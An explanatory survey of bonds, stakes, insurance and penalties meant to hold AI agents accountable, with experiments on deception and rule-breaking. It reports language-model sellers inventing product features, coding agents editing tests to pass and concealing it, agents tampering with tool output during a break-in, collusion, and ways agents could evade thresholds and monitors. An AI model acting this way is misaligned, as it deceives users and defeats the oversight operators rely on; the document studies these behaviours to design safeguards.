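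An agent with a reputation below 0.5 would gain by starting again under a new identity, so AgentCity depends on linking the new agent to the same owner. Software checks for unusual behaviour and for agents that vote suspiciously alike, and it can freeze an agent's work. A panel of at least five people then decides whether to reduce the agent's reputation or slash the owner's stake. Panel members also have stakes, which a two-thirds majority can take.

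AgentCity requires a stake of about 3.8 times the possible profit, so an agent that could steal half of the value it handled would have to stake about 1.9 times that value. *Tempting the Agent* arrives at a much lower figure because it assumes that a cheating agent is always caught and loses its whole stake, and because it also counts fees and the cost of starting again.

The design assumes that the software agent registering owners is trustworthy. An owner who enrols under several names could still escape a bad record, and one willing to lose the stake can keep cheating until the panel acts.

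Ruan and Zhang planned to test the system in a simulated economy where 200 language-model agents share limited resources and work on common projects. Sixty percent would be cooperative, 25 percent self-interested and 15 percent hostile. The experiment compares four versions:

| Version | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Baseline | No rules |
| Emergent | Rules written into the agents' instructions |
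| Structural | Rules enforced by smart contracts, without economic incentives |
| Full | Smart contracts, economic incentives and simulated human judges |

Each version would run ten times, for 200 rounds each time. Halfway through each run, the researchers would remove 20 agents with high reputations, declare one finished project a failure, and add 15 hostile agents, five of which vote together. The researchers predicted that penalties would occur early and become rarer as owners corrected their agents.

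As of the April 2026 paper, these experiments were still in progress. Ruan and Zhang had completed only small pilot studies with mock contracts, which showed that the setup worked and that the versions produced different behaviour. Even the full experiment would not isolate the effect of slashing, because the last version adds penalties, rewards and judges together. The simulated judges also follow fixed rules, so the test cannot show how real owners would respond to losing money.

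## Bonds behind an AI agent's promises: a working prototype and a legal proposal

ERC-8004 can record that an agent broke a promise, but it doesn't require anyone to pay when that happens. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system that does. Under verifiable agent insurance (VAI), the company that develops and runs an agent promises that the agent will not do certain things, and deposits money that users receive if the agent does them.

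Without such a system, customers depend largely on the provider's goodwill. In July 2025 an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a customer's live database, and Replit's chief executive publicly promised a refund as a goodwill gesture. The 2025 business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic limit each company's liability to twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. Under that limit, a customer who pays $200 a month can recover at most $2,400.

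### From promise to payout

Suppose a provider promises that its email assistant will write only to addresses on an approved list. The provider registers a small program that checks a log for emails to any other address, along with the list, a payout of 0.1 ETH and a reserve of 1 ETH. A smart contract holds the reserve and stores digital fingerprints of the program and the list, so the provider cannot later change either one unnoticed.

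During each session, recording software logs each tool the agent uses, with its inputs and reported result, and any permission the user gives through an approval prompt. After each record, the software signs a fingerprint of the log so far and sends it to the user. Before each action, it signs an announcement and holds the action back until the user's software has stored the signature. By default, it posts a fingerprint to the blockchain after ten records or 30 seconds. The log itself stays with the provider because it may contain private data.

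A user who thinks the assistant wrote to a stranger files a challenge and posts a bond. The contract sets aside 0.1 ETH from the reserve, and the provider has three days to send the log to an independent verifier. The verifier compares the log with the fingerprints and runs the registered program. If the program finds a violation, the contract pays the user the 0.1 ETH and returns the bond. Otherwise the 0.1 ETH goes back to the reserve and the provider gets the bond. A user who gets no verdict within ten days can withdraw the challenge and recover the bond.

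The same log always produces the same verdict, so VAI doesn't need a vote like the ones UMA and Kleros hold. Recording a session costs less than a cent in blockchain fees and delays each action by less than a tenth of a second. Filing a challenge costs about half a cent.

Each promise can produce only one payout per session, so a provider pays no more if its assistant emails a thousand strangers in one session than if it emails one.

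### Why missing records count against the provider

The provider keeps the log that could be used against it, so it has a reason to delete or change records. VAI removes the benefit of doing so. If the log is missing, arrives late or does not match the fingerprints, the verifier rules for the user as if it had found a violation.

Hua and colleagues tested this in 16 challenges on the blockchain Base. The provider won the six that concerned permitted actions, and the user won eight that involved forbidden actions or altered evidence. In the other two, the agent wrote a file outside its permitted folder and the provider deleted the record before posting any fingerprint. The user lost the challenge filed without a signed fingerprint because the remaining log looked clean, but won the one filed with a signed fingerprint because the provider could no longer produce a log that matched it.

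Agents may also tamper with records. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation of an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had altered their tools' output in about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators reviewed.

The strict rule also causes some false slashes. If the provider's computer crashes and loses records that the user already holds signatures for, the provider pays even if the agent did nothing wrong.

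### What the tests found

Hua and colleagues tested detection on three benchmarks. In AgentDojo, attackers hide instructions, such as an order to send money, in emails and other material the agent reads. In τ³-bench, customer-service agents for an airline and a shop must follow company policies. ClawsBench consists of office tasks in simulated workplace software.

AgentDojo records whether each attack succeeded, but τ³-bench and ClawsBench do not record every broken rule. Three language models therefore labelled 388 runs from those two benchmarks, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct. The researchers then repeated the tests on both benchmarks with software that kept better records, such as the user's approval of an exact action.

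| Benchmark | Runs with a violation | Detected | Detected with better records | Runs without a violation | False positives | False positives with better records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 427 | 399 | Not retested | 194 | 16 | Not retested |
| τ³-bench | 274 | 49 | 164 | 53 | 1 | 1 |
| ClawsBench | 8 | 3 | 3 | 51 | 3 | 5 |
| All | 709 | 451 (63.6%) | 566 (79.8%) | 298 | 20 (6.7%) | 22 (7.4%) |

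The totals depend heavily on AgentDojo, which supplied 60 percent of the violating runs. VAI caught 93 percent of violations there but only 18 percent on τ³-bench, which is closer to ordinary customer service. At least one AgentDojo promise named the phishing link used in an attack, which a provider would not normally know in advance.

Better records raised detection on τ³-bench to 60 percent. In 81 of the runs that VAI still missed, a program would have had to judge whether the agent's statements to the customer were supported by information from the customer or the agent's tools. An agent that invents a fact fails this check. VAI is therefore weakest on the violations that most resemble deception, because detecting them requires understanding what the agent said.

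The labels are also uncertain. When two people checked 30 runs from each benchmark, they agreed with the language models on 27 from τ³-bench and 24 from ClawsBench. They found five violations in the ClawsBench sample, but the models had found only one of them.

### How often the wrong session gets paid

The false positive rate of 6.7 percent is the share of the 298 runs without a labelled violation in which VAI reported one. The share of payouts that would be justified depends on how common violations are, so it need not be 93.3 percent.

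Suppose 2 percent of sessions contain a violation and users challenge every session. Out of 1,000 sessions:

| | Sessions | Chance of a payout | Payouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a violation | 20 | 63.6% | 13 |
| Without a violation | 980 | 6.7% | 66 |

About 84 percent of payouts would go to sessions without a violation. Better records would reduce this share only to 82 percent, because they also raise the false-positive rate slightly. Even with better records, the false-positive rate would have to fall below about 1.6 percent for most payouts to go to sessions with a violation.

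The user's bond should keep people from challenging every session. In this example, a random challenge succeeds about 8 percent of the time, so a user who challenges at random loses money on average if the bond is more than about 8.5 percent of the payout. If users challenged every session with a violation but only a tenth of the others, the share of payouts made by mistake would fall to about 34 percent.

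However, some false positives are easy to provoke. In one test, a user asked the agent to email hotel details to their wife and gave her address in the message. VAI reported a violation because the address was not on the approved list. In 15 of the 22 false positives, the user had similarly given permission in ordinary language. A dishonest user could make such a request on purpose and collect the payout. Hua and colleagues accept that users may trick an agent into a real violation, since a good agent should resist, but here the agent would only have followed a legitimate instruction.

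False positives also weaken the provider's incentive to make its agent behave. If the payout were $100 and every session were challenged, the provider in the example would pay an average of $7.85 per session. Halving the rate of violations would save it only $0.57, while eliminating false positives would save about $6.58. Such a bond therefore encourages the provider to improve its record-keeping first.

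### What the prototype takes on trust

VAI depends on the provider installing the recording software correctly and running every action through it. A provider could cheat by giving its agent an unrecorded tool or passing work to another agent that keeps no log. Even if the provider is honest, the log can be too vague. If an agent runs a command that deletes files, the log shows the command but may not show which files it deleted.

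The system also relies on an honest and punctual verifier. Hua and colleagues suggest that a cryptographic proof could replace the verifier, but their prototype does not use one.

Promises must be objective enough for a program to check, such as "never pay more than $500" rather than "never mislead a customer". Hua and colleagues give the example of an agent that published an article attacking a software developer who had rejected its work. VAI could record that the article was published but could not determine whether it was defamatory.

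A provider can also empty its own reserve. If it knows how to trigger a violation, it can do so in sessions it controls and collect the payouts before real victims file claims. Anyone could see the drained reserve on the blockchain, so the provider would lose its reputation, but it could return under another name.

*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a similar system, Recourse. It first tries to repair the damage, for example by restoring a deleted database from a backup, and then pays for what remains, up to a cap. In one simulation of database failures, it left 2,470 units of harm uncompensated, compared with 5,000 for a system that attempted repairs but paid nothing.

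The bond paid for 1,198 units of that improvement, less than half, and the remaining 1,332 came from actions that Recourse blocked. An escrow account controlled by one company, with the same payout rules, achieved exactly the same result. A blockchain therefore helps only when users do not trust a company to hold and release the money.

### Alston's mandatory bonds

In VAI, the provider posts a bond voluntarily and is usually a company that a customer could sue. Eric Alston, the law professor who co-wrote the survey of staked networks, is concerned with agents that leave victims with nobody to sue. Legal Theory Blog's *Alston on Bonded Penalties for AI Agents* (2026) carries the abstract of his paper, *Whom Do You Sue?*

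Alston focuses mainly on harm that arises when many agents interact on behalf of owners whom no court can reach. Each agent's actions may be harmless on their own, and the owners may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay. He also prefers bonds to ordinary liability for a wider group, including known owners with little money and parties who hide their use of agents.

His proposal combines five elements:

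- An agent must have a bond to get the credential that lets it take part in a market or network.
- The market or network holds the money, and claims against the bond take priority.
- The agent forfeits the money automatically when a defined event occurs.
- Exclusion applies to the same credential, so an agent that loses it can no longer take part.
- The bond covers harm to outsiders, including harm that many agents cause together.

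Each element already exists, and Alston presents the combination as his contribution. He points to staked blockchains and to busy commercial marketplaces that hold reserves and act when a participant crosses a threshold. These examples show that such rules can operate quickly among strangers, but not how much misconduct they prevent.

He argues that a bond should influence an optimising agent more directly than a lawsuit because the loss is immediate, follows a mechanical rule and comes out of resources the agent controls. A lawsuit may take years and depends on how a court interprets the law. The argument assumes that the bond affects something the agent is trying to optimise.

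Harm that many agents cause together is especially hard to penalise. Suppose 1,000 agents each cause $1,000 of a $1 million loss, and the rule divides the loss equally, so each agent forfeits $1,000. If one agent stops contributing, the total falls to $999,000 and each of the 1,000 shares falls to $999. That agent saves only $1 by preventing $1,000 of harm. Charging each agent for its own contribution would fix this, but someone would have to trace the contributions. Either rule might also punish agents that deceived nobody.

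### Why Alston names no optimal bond

Alston does not propose an optimal amount because the agent's behaviour changes in response to the rule. Any penalty becomes part of the objective that an optimising agent pursues, or that its developers train it to pursue. He expects agents to adapt faster and more completely than people usually do.

For example, an agent might lose its bond if it makes an unauthorised payment of more than $1,000. An agent that learns this rule can make two unauthorised payments of $600 and keep its bond, so the bond doesn't deter them even if it is large enough to deter a single payment of $1,200.

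Adaptation can also make detection less likely. If an agent learns to cut its detection probability from 50 to 10 percent, the bond must be nine times as large to deter it, assuming the agent loses its gain when caught. Someone still has to set the amount and revise it as agents change. Alston instead compares kinds of rules, asking which triggers resist manipulation, which forms of collateral remain accessible and where people must use their judgement. He thinks different markets should keep different rules.

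*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) also warns that advanced agents will learn to stay just below fixed limits, and recommends that monitors use changing measures that the agents cannot see. Secret triggers are harder to evade, but also harder for an honest agent to obey, and they are hard to combine with automatic forfeiture under rules that everyone knows in advance.

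### The Google DeepMind proposals

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider how artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any task that people routinely do, might emerge from a network of less capable agents. They propose controlled markets for such agents, with several safeguards in case one fails. One safeguard is a bond that an agent must place in escrow before it accepts a task with serious consequences.

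An independent AI overseer would decide whether the agent had acted maliciously or negligently. If so, the bond would go to the victim or to an insurance pool. This arrangement could penalise lies and careless work that no simple program can detect, but the penalty would depend on the overseer's judgement. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people could manipulate the AI judges used in such a market, and say that independent bodies should provide and strictly test these judges.

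Unlike the agents that Alston's proposal mainly addresses, every agent in this market would have a verified legal owner, even if another agent had created it. Victims could therefore seek compensation from the owner as well as from the bond.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a later paper from Google DeepMind, applies bonds to work that agents hire other agents to do. The agent doing the work posts a bond, and its client can challenge the result during a fixed period by posting a matching one. If software cannot settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides. A client who discovers an error after the period ends can damage the agent's reputation but cannot take its bond.

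Responsibility passes back along the chain of contracts. If A hires B, and B hires C, then A holds B responsible for C's mistakes, and B must recover the money from C. In a long chain, an agent would either accept responsibility for everything done further down it or stop and ask a person for permission. Neither Google DeepMind paper tests its bonds in an experiment.

### When a lawsuit deters more than a bond

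Ordinary liability has an advantage when victims know whom to sue. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) explains that the threat of paying for harm gives companies a reason to find and fix dangers before release. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (Lopez, 2026) points out that California knew whom to sue because the agents belonged to OpenAI. In October 2026, two US senators had announced a bill to make companies liable when their agents break into other people's systems.

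The following example shows where each approach is stronger. Suppose an agent could cause $100,000 of harm. A lawsuit has a 30 percent chance of success, while a bond of $10,000 has a 60 percent chance of forfeiture:

| Owner | Expected loss from a lawsuit | Expected loss from the bond |
|---|---|---|
| Company that can pay in full | $30,000 | $6,000 |
| Known person with $10,000 in assets besides the bond | $3,000 | $6,000 |
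| Person nobody can identify | $0 | $6,000 |

Replacing liability with this bond would greatly weaken deterrence for a wealthy company, but the bond is the stronger deterrent when the owner is poor or impossible to find. The bond and liability can also work together, provided that paying the bond does not protect the owner from a lawsuit.

Better identification would make lawsuits more useful. AI Frontiers describes a registry that links each agent to a responsible legal person without revealing that person's name in every transaction, much like a car's licence plate. Such a registry would leave fewer cases where a bond is the only remedy, but it would not help when the responsible person has no money.

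Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) considers three ways to deal with harm from agents, which D'Souza summarises as ordinary liability, immunity for companies that take approved precautions, and compensation without proof of fault. The last helps victims quickly, but if all companies pay equally into the compensation fund, a careless company has little reason to improve.

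Insurance can preserve that incentive if insurers charge more for dangerous agents or refuse to cover them. Tomašev and colleagues recommend both. Insurance works less well if insurers cannot observe the provider's precautions, the problem Shavell identified. Insurers also have little experience from which to estimate the risks of new agents.

### When the harm exceeds the bond

Each arrangement deals differently with losses above its limit:

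| Arrangement | What the victim receives | What happens to the rest of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable agent insurance | A fixed payout | The victim bears it or makes a claim under the provider's ordinary terms |
| Recourse | The measured loss, up to a cap | It remains uncovered |
| Alston's bond | Money from the bond | The victim bears it if nobody can reach the owner |
| Google DeepMind's proposed market | The bond, or money from an insurance pool | The victim can pursue the registered owner |
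| Ordinary liability | Damages, up to the defendant's assets and any contractual limit | The victim bears it |
| Liability insurance | Damages, up to the policy limit | The insured party owes it but may be unable to pay |

Hua and colleagues discuss a case in which an attacker tricked a bot into sending about $150,000 in cryptocurrency. VAI might have detected the payment, but a payout of 0.1 ETH is worth only a few hundred dollars. A provider could promise more, but Hua and colleagues give no method for choosing the payout or the reserve.

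A reserve can also run out when a single fault affects many users. The 1 ETH in the email example covers ten payouts. An eleventh successful claimant has to wait until someone adds money, and VAI cannot force the provider to do so. The same weakness arises when one stake backs several services on EigenLayer.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested a bond ten times as large as the maximum payout. It covered eight simultaneous failures but not sixteen. They exclude some kinds of harm, including leaked data, irreversible transfers and damage to reputation, because nobody can reliably measure or limit the loss in advance.

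### Who cannot afford to take part

In one of Recourse's sample contracts, an agent that changes the structure of a database needs a bond of $50,000 to guarantee payouts of up to $5,000. If capital costs 10 percent a year, the bond costs $5,000 a year even when nothing goes wrong. A large company can treat this as a minor expense, but an independent developer may not be able to afford it.

A developer can still sell an agent without a guarantee under a voluntary system, but under Alston's proposal an agent without a bond gets no credential and cannot enter the market. Under ordinary liability, the developer can start work without a deposit, but victims may have nothing to collect.

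An underwriter could post the bond for a fee. This would help careful developers with little cash, provided the underwriter could tell they were careful. Crowdfund Insider's *Researchers Propose Agentic Risk Standard For AI Agent Transactions* describes a proposed standard that adds underwriting and collateral to escrow.

The cost can also exclude victims. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a client must match the agent's stake to challenge its work. A client who lost $2,000 to an agent with a $10,000 stake would have to put up $10,000 before making a claim. Tomašev and colleagues also worry that careful checking will become a "luxury good", leaving poorer users with less reliable agents. They recommend a minimum standard of reliability for everyone.

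Lopez imagines an AI agent that has no owner, controls its own cryptocurrency and has copied itself to a rented server. Nobody has documented such an agent, but Lopez argues that existing technology would allow it. Pearson's *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* considers whether requiring these agents to hold assets would make them more cautious by giving them something to lose. Pearson notes that AI agents cannot legally own anything at present.

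Broughel, in *Operation Chokepoint for AI Agents*, replies that such a requirement works only on agents that need banks, hosting companies or other lawful services, because an agent that can do without them never has to post a bond. Most agents may well need these services, but the costs of the requirement fall on those that comply.

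## An experiment on whether penalties make language-model sellers honest

The threat of a loss deters an AI agent from deception only if it affects what the agent does. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this in simulated online markets where language models write product listings and can invent features. A seller that attracts too many complaints loses reputation, which reduces its sales. Sellers post no deposit, so the experiment does not test slashing directly. But slashing raises the same questions of whether a penalty based on imperfect evidence can spare honest participants and whether a language model behaves differently after a penalty.

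The markets used real catalogues with 3,350 brands and about 794,000 products. In each market, 30 sellers competed for five or six rounds. A seller saw some of its product's true features and its rivals' listings, then wrote its own listing. Buyers preferred listings with more desirable features, so a seller could win sales by falsely claiming, for example, that a product was waterproof. Yang and colleagues measured fabrication as the share of added features that the product did not have, but the platform saw only complaints.

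They tested two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, and two closed ones, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash.

### Instructions to be honest

Before testing penalties, Yang and colleagues tried six wordings of an instruction to be honest, including a polite request, a strict prohibition and an ethical appeal. They also told the sellers that their only objective was to beat competitors. With an honesty instruction, 43 to 93 percent of the features that sellers added were false, compared with 82 to 99 percent without one.

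The most effective wording was a warning that false claims would lead to complaints, a lower reputation and a penalty. It reduced fabrication to 48 percent for GPT-4.1-mini and 43 percent for Gemini, but only to 81 percent for Gemma and 72 percent for Llama.

The results show how the models handled conflicting instructions, since sellers were asked to be honest but also pushed to win. One version of the sales pressure included the instruction "Ignore generic disclaimers", which a model could reasonably take to cover the request for honesty. The models may lie less without such pressure.

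### How the penalty works

The platform gives each seller a reputation *r* between 0 and 1. Reputation recovers a little each round, and complaints reduce it by

penalty = *c* × (1 + *λr*) × max(0, *D* − *τ*).

Here *D* is the seller's complaint rate, *τ* is the threshold below which complaints bring no penalty, *c* sets the overall severity, and *λ* sets how much the severity rises with reputation.

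In the simulation, about 5 percent of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, and the threshold is 7.5 percent. A seller with a complaint rate of 5 percent loses nothing, while one with a rate of 17.5 percent is penalised for the 10 points above the threshold. If *c* is 1, the penalty for those 10 points is 0.1 for a seller with no reputation. With the study's *λ* of about 3.6, it is 0.46 for a seller with a perfect reputation, or 2.3 stars out of five.

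Penalties are more severe for sellers with higher reputations because Yang and colleagues assume that buyers check trusted sellers less. In their model, a misled buyer is 4.6 times as likely to complain about a seller with no reputation as about one with a perfect reputation. When deception is less likely to be detected, a larger penalty is needed to deter it, as in the deterrence condition for slashing.

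The threshold partly undoes this correction. Suppose a seller misleads a fifth of its buyers. If 60 percent of the misled buyers complain when the seller is unknown, the complaint rate is 16 percent, well above the threshold. If only 13 percent of them complain when the seller is fully trusted, the rate is 6.6 percent, which is below the threshold, so the penalty is zero however large the multiplier is.

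### What honest sellers lose

Without a threshold, mistaken complaints keep an honest seller's reputation permanently below the maximum. Under a fixed penalty per complaint, the reputation settles at about 1 − *c* × (false-complaint rate) / (recovery rate). For example, it settles at about 0.75 if *c* is 1, the false-complaint rate is 5 percent and the recovery rate is 20 percent.

Yang and colleagues compared the share of sales that honest sellers kept under different rules:

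| Rule | Sales kept |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 100% |
| Threshold, with severity rising with reputation | 100% |
| Average that gives recent complaints more weight | 96% |
| Average over the seller's whole history | 96% |
| Penalty once accumulated complaints pass a limit | 96% |
| Fixed penalty per complaint | 91% |
| Severity rising with reputation, no threshold | 89% |

The threshold protects honest sellers best when they have many sales. An honest seller with 1,000 sales and a 5 percent chance of a mistaken complaint on each will almost never exceed the 7.5 percent threshold. With 40 sales, it will exceed the threshold by bad luck about 14 percent of the time. A slashing rule based on complaints would have the same problem, and the effects would last longer because a forfeited deposit, unlike a reputation, does not recover over time.

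The platform must also know how common mistaken complaints are. Yang and colleagues propose estimating this from the sellers with the fewest complaints, which works as long as nearly honest sellers are the largest group.

A dishonest seller could try to stay just below the threshold. When the researchers told models to do this, the models misjudged it. Between 47 and 77 percent of the features they added were false, and their reputations collapsed. A seller that calculated perfectly could cause a small amount of harm without penalty, about 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1. This would rise to 0.125 if mistaken complaints were four times as common. More capable models may come closer to calculating perfectly.

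### Does the penalty change what sellers do?

To separate the effect of losing sales from the effect of extra text in the prompt, Yang and colleagues ran four versions of the market:

| Does lying reduce reputation and sales? | Note to the seller |
|---|---|
| No | None |
| No | Generic advice to review its work |
| Yes | Generic advice to review its work |
| Yes | Warning that its score and sales have fallen |

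A seller received the warning only after its score fell. The warning was that something the seller had changed in its last listing was hurting it, and that it should reverse the change. It did not mention honesty. The generic advice was about as long and appeared in the same rounds, so any difference in their effects should come from their content.

The generic advice changed fabrication by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding the penalty to this advice made almost no difference, even though sellers could see their ratings and knew that sales depended on them. The penalty and the warning together reduced fabrication by 0.57 and 0.62 in the two open models, and by 0.17 and 0.34 in the two closed ones.

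Those reductions come from a version that repeated the warning in every later round. When sellers saw the warning only after their reputations fell, they went back to inventing features once their reputations recovered.

Yang and colleagues interpret the result as self-interest, since sellers lied when lying carried no penalty and held back when it reduced their sales. But the warning also ordered sellers to reverse their last change, and they may simply have obeyed it. No version gave the warning to sellers whose sales had not fallen, so the experiment does not show whether it would have worked without any penalty.

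The weak effect of the penalty alone is probably the more useful finding for slashing. It suggests that deducting money from an agent's account may not change its behaviour unless the network or the operator also tells the agent what it lost and which action caused the loss.

Stating the rule in advance was not enough to stop fabrication. In another test, the prompt stated every round that false claims lead to complaints, a lower reputation and fewer sales. Under the penalty, in 27 to 69 percent of their written explanations, sellers blamed a loss on their own added claims and decided to remove them, but fabrication stayed near 0.5. A seller may therefore keep lying even when it can explain why lying hurts it. With the warning after a fall, sellers blamed their added claims and decided to remove them in 62 to 80 percent of explanations, and fabrication dropped to between 0.06 and 0.31.

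The four models date from 2024 and 2025 and are much less capable than those of late 2026. Five or six rounds are also too few to show whether sellers would eventually learn from the penalty without a warning, or find better ways to avoid complaints.

### A market with a deposit

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to slashing. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all run by GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. A good product cost $4 to make and sold for $8. A poor one cost $2, so a seller made $6 by passing it off as good, compared with $4 from an honest sale.

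In one market, buyers could only rate sellers. In the other, a seller could also back a claim of high quality with an $8 stake. A buyer who received a poor product could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the stake. If buyers challenge a false claim with probability *p*, a seller who makes one earns 6 − 8*p* dollars on average, which is less than the $4 an honest seller earns when *p* is above 1/4.

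That threshold applies to a single sale. Each seller had $18 a round for production, enough for nine poor products or four good ones. If the stakes did not come out of this budget, a seller would earn 9 × (6 − 8*p*) dollars from nine false claims and $16 from four honest ones, so the penalty would deter deception only if *p* were above about 0.53.

Deceptive sales fell from an average of 45.8 to 14.0 per run when stakes were available, or from about 13 to 3 percent of all sales. Sellers' profits rose by almost a third, and buyers' gains nearly doubled. Each market was run only five times, and the results varied widely.

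It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the threat of losing money. Every product on offer sold, so bad ratings cost sellers nothing. Because the stake was optional, a seller could also lie without one and still make $6. A seller interested only in profit would have lied every time in both markets, but GPT-4o rarely did. The prompt in the market with stakes also described the penalty and gave an example of the loss, and this wording alone may have discouraged lying.

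Lei and colleagues then let sellers exchange messages and added bad financial news. With ratings alone, deceptive sales averaged 7.4 after news of higher platform fees, 9.6 after a debt warning and 9.8 after news of a price war. Stakes reduced these averages to 0, 1.0 and 8.0, so they barely helped in the price war. Even without stakes, sellers deceived buyers much less than in the original market, where sellers could not talk to each other. Changing the setup therefore affected deception at least as much as adding stakes did.

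### Fines and audits with newer models

Inducements to deceive still work on newer models. *DecepEval* (2026) found that adding pressure, incentives, opportunities or conflicts to neutral tasks increased deception across nine frontier models.

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, varied the penalty itself. Twelve models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, acted as a company's purchasing assistant. An environmental regulation covered the purchase, and the cheapest certified supplier cost $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. The prompt described the regulation as mandatory, merely mentioned it, or said that following it was optional. It also gave different fines and chances of an audit. Averaged across the models, the share of certified choices was:

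| Description of the rule | No fine mentioned | $2,400 fine, audit unlikely | $4,800 fine, audit possible | $7,200 fine, audit likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 98% | 84% | 95% | 99% |
| Merely mentioned | 70% | 45% | 84% | 92% |
| Optional | 15% | 34% | 56% | 73% |

A small fine that was unlikely to be imposed reduced compliance with a rule that most models would otherwise have followed. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centres in which parents came late more often after a fine was introduced, apparently because they treated the fine as a price. When the rule was optional, even the small fine increased compliance, since few models followed the rule without one.

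The models differed widely in ways the averages don't show. Under the mandatory rule, Gemini 3 Flash complied every time when the prompt mentioned no fine, 34 percent of the time with the small fine, and every time with the large one. GPT-OSS-120B always complied.

The fine and the chance of an audit rose together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more. It also measured open rule-breaking, since the assistant mentioned the rule or its enforcement in 96 percent of violations. An agent that hides what it is doing may respond differently to penalties.

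News of an actual penalty strongly affected some models. When the fine was small and the prompt only mentioned the rule, Grok complied 8 percent of the time. This rose to 92 percent after a colleague reported that another office had just paid a fine. As in Yang and colleagues' markets, a reported loss changed behaviour more than a stated rule. But when the fine was small, a tight deadline could reduce compliance to 9 percent or less for every model.

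In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) examined the threat of detection without a stated penalty. They gave coding agents a specification and a set of tests, one of which contradicted the specification. They counted an agent as cheating if it edited the tests or changed its program to pass the faulty one. Some agents received a notice that a human auditor would review every change to their files.

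| Model | Cheated without the notice | Cheated with the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 100% |

In the main analysis, which excluded Kimi and Gemini, the overall effect was not statistically significant. The notice clearly reduced cheating by GPT-5.6 and Kimi, but Ozer and Nti had not planned these comparisons for individual models.

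A clearer instruction worked better. When the researchers told agents that the specification took priority and that they could leave the faulty test failing, none of the seven models cheated in 280 attempts. Much of the cheating may therefore have come from confusion about which instruction mattered more. But that confusion does not explain why many agents hid what they had done. GPT-5.6 clearly explained the conflict in only 19 of the 103 cases where it cheated, and Gemini never clearly explained it when it cheated.

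The models' statements were again a poor guide to their behaviour. GPT-5.6 had rejected the dishonest shortcut in all 200 hypothetical dilemmas that Ozer and Nti gave it.

### Retraining after a penalty

An operator might respond to losing a deposit by retraining its agent, but none of these experiments retrained the agents. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested several kinds of retraining on an agent with a reason to deceive. Only one clearly reduced how often it deceived, from 51 to 40 percent. Another kind used conversations graded for deception. In a comparison without the incentive to deceive, it raised the success rate of the agent's lies from 41 percent to 76 or 77 percent, even when the training was meant to encourage honesty.

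## Experiments on deposits, fines and informer rewards among colluding agents

When agents collude to deceive, the best witnesses are the colluders themselves, who profit from keeping quiet. Competition authorities have the same problem with human cartels, and some offer leniency to a member who informs on the rest. In *Breaking the Secret*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) go further and pay the informer with the other members' deposits.

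### Paying the first informer

In one design, every agent posts an honesty deposit before it can take on tasks. An agent that reports a plan to collude before the group carries it out wins the other members' deposits, and only the first valid report earns the reward. Suppose four agents with deposits of 100 agree to collude and one informs. All four forfeit their deposits, so the informer looks like any other offender, but a smart contract pays 400 to an anonymous account that the informer controls. The informer gains 300 overall, while each of the others loses 100. An agent will therefore keep quiet only if it expects to earn more than 300 by colluding.

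The reward grows with the size of the group. The hardest group to break up is a pair, because the two can split all the work between them and the informer gains only one deposit. Liu and colleagues therefore require a deposit of at least

(number of tasks / 2) × (profit per task).

For 1,000 tasks that each bring a profit of 10, the deposit must be at least 5,000. If ten agents shared those tasks honestly, each would earn 1,000, so the deposit would be five times an honest agent's profit. The formula also leaves out what colluders save by skipping work, and including those savings would raise the required deposit.

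### Safeguards and ways around them

To discourage false reports, an informer has to post a second deposit of the same size, which it loses if the network's manager rejects the report. An agent that falsely accuses three others gains 300 if the manager believes it and loses 100 if not, so lying is profitable only if the manager believes more than a quarter of false reports. The reward grows in proportion to the deposit, so a larger deposit doesn't change this threshold. Preventing false accusations therefore depends on how accurately the manager verifies reports, although Liu and colleagues argue that a large enough deposit makes lying unprofitable.

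An agent might also collude, collect the profits and then report the others. The design therefore pays nothing for reports made after the collusion has begun to cause harm. Informers must report earlier to be paid, but early reports are harder to prove because the manager verifies a report by watching whether the accused agents do what it predicted. If they abandon the plan, the report counts as false and the informer loses its deposit. Liu and colleagues reply that colluders who had posted collateral with each other would forfeit it to the informer by backing out, but this does not help the informer if they posted none.

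Colluders can use collateral to deter each other from informing. In the example, each could lock up more than 300 and agree to forfeit it if it informs. Liu and colleagues counter this by hiding the informer's identity. The informer signs its report with a ring signature, which proves that someone in a chosen set of agents signed without revealing who. In a network of ten agents, the signature alone gives the colluders a one in ten chance of guessing correctly, but they already know that the informer is probably one of four. They may not even need to identify the informer, because their contract could destroy everyone's collateral whenever the network slashes the group. An informer would then lose more than it gained, even if it stayed anonymous.

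None of the safeguards stops an agent from talking three others into a plan in order to report it.

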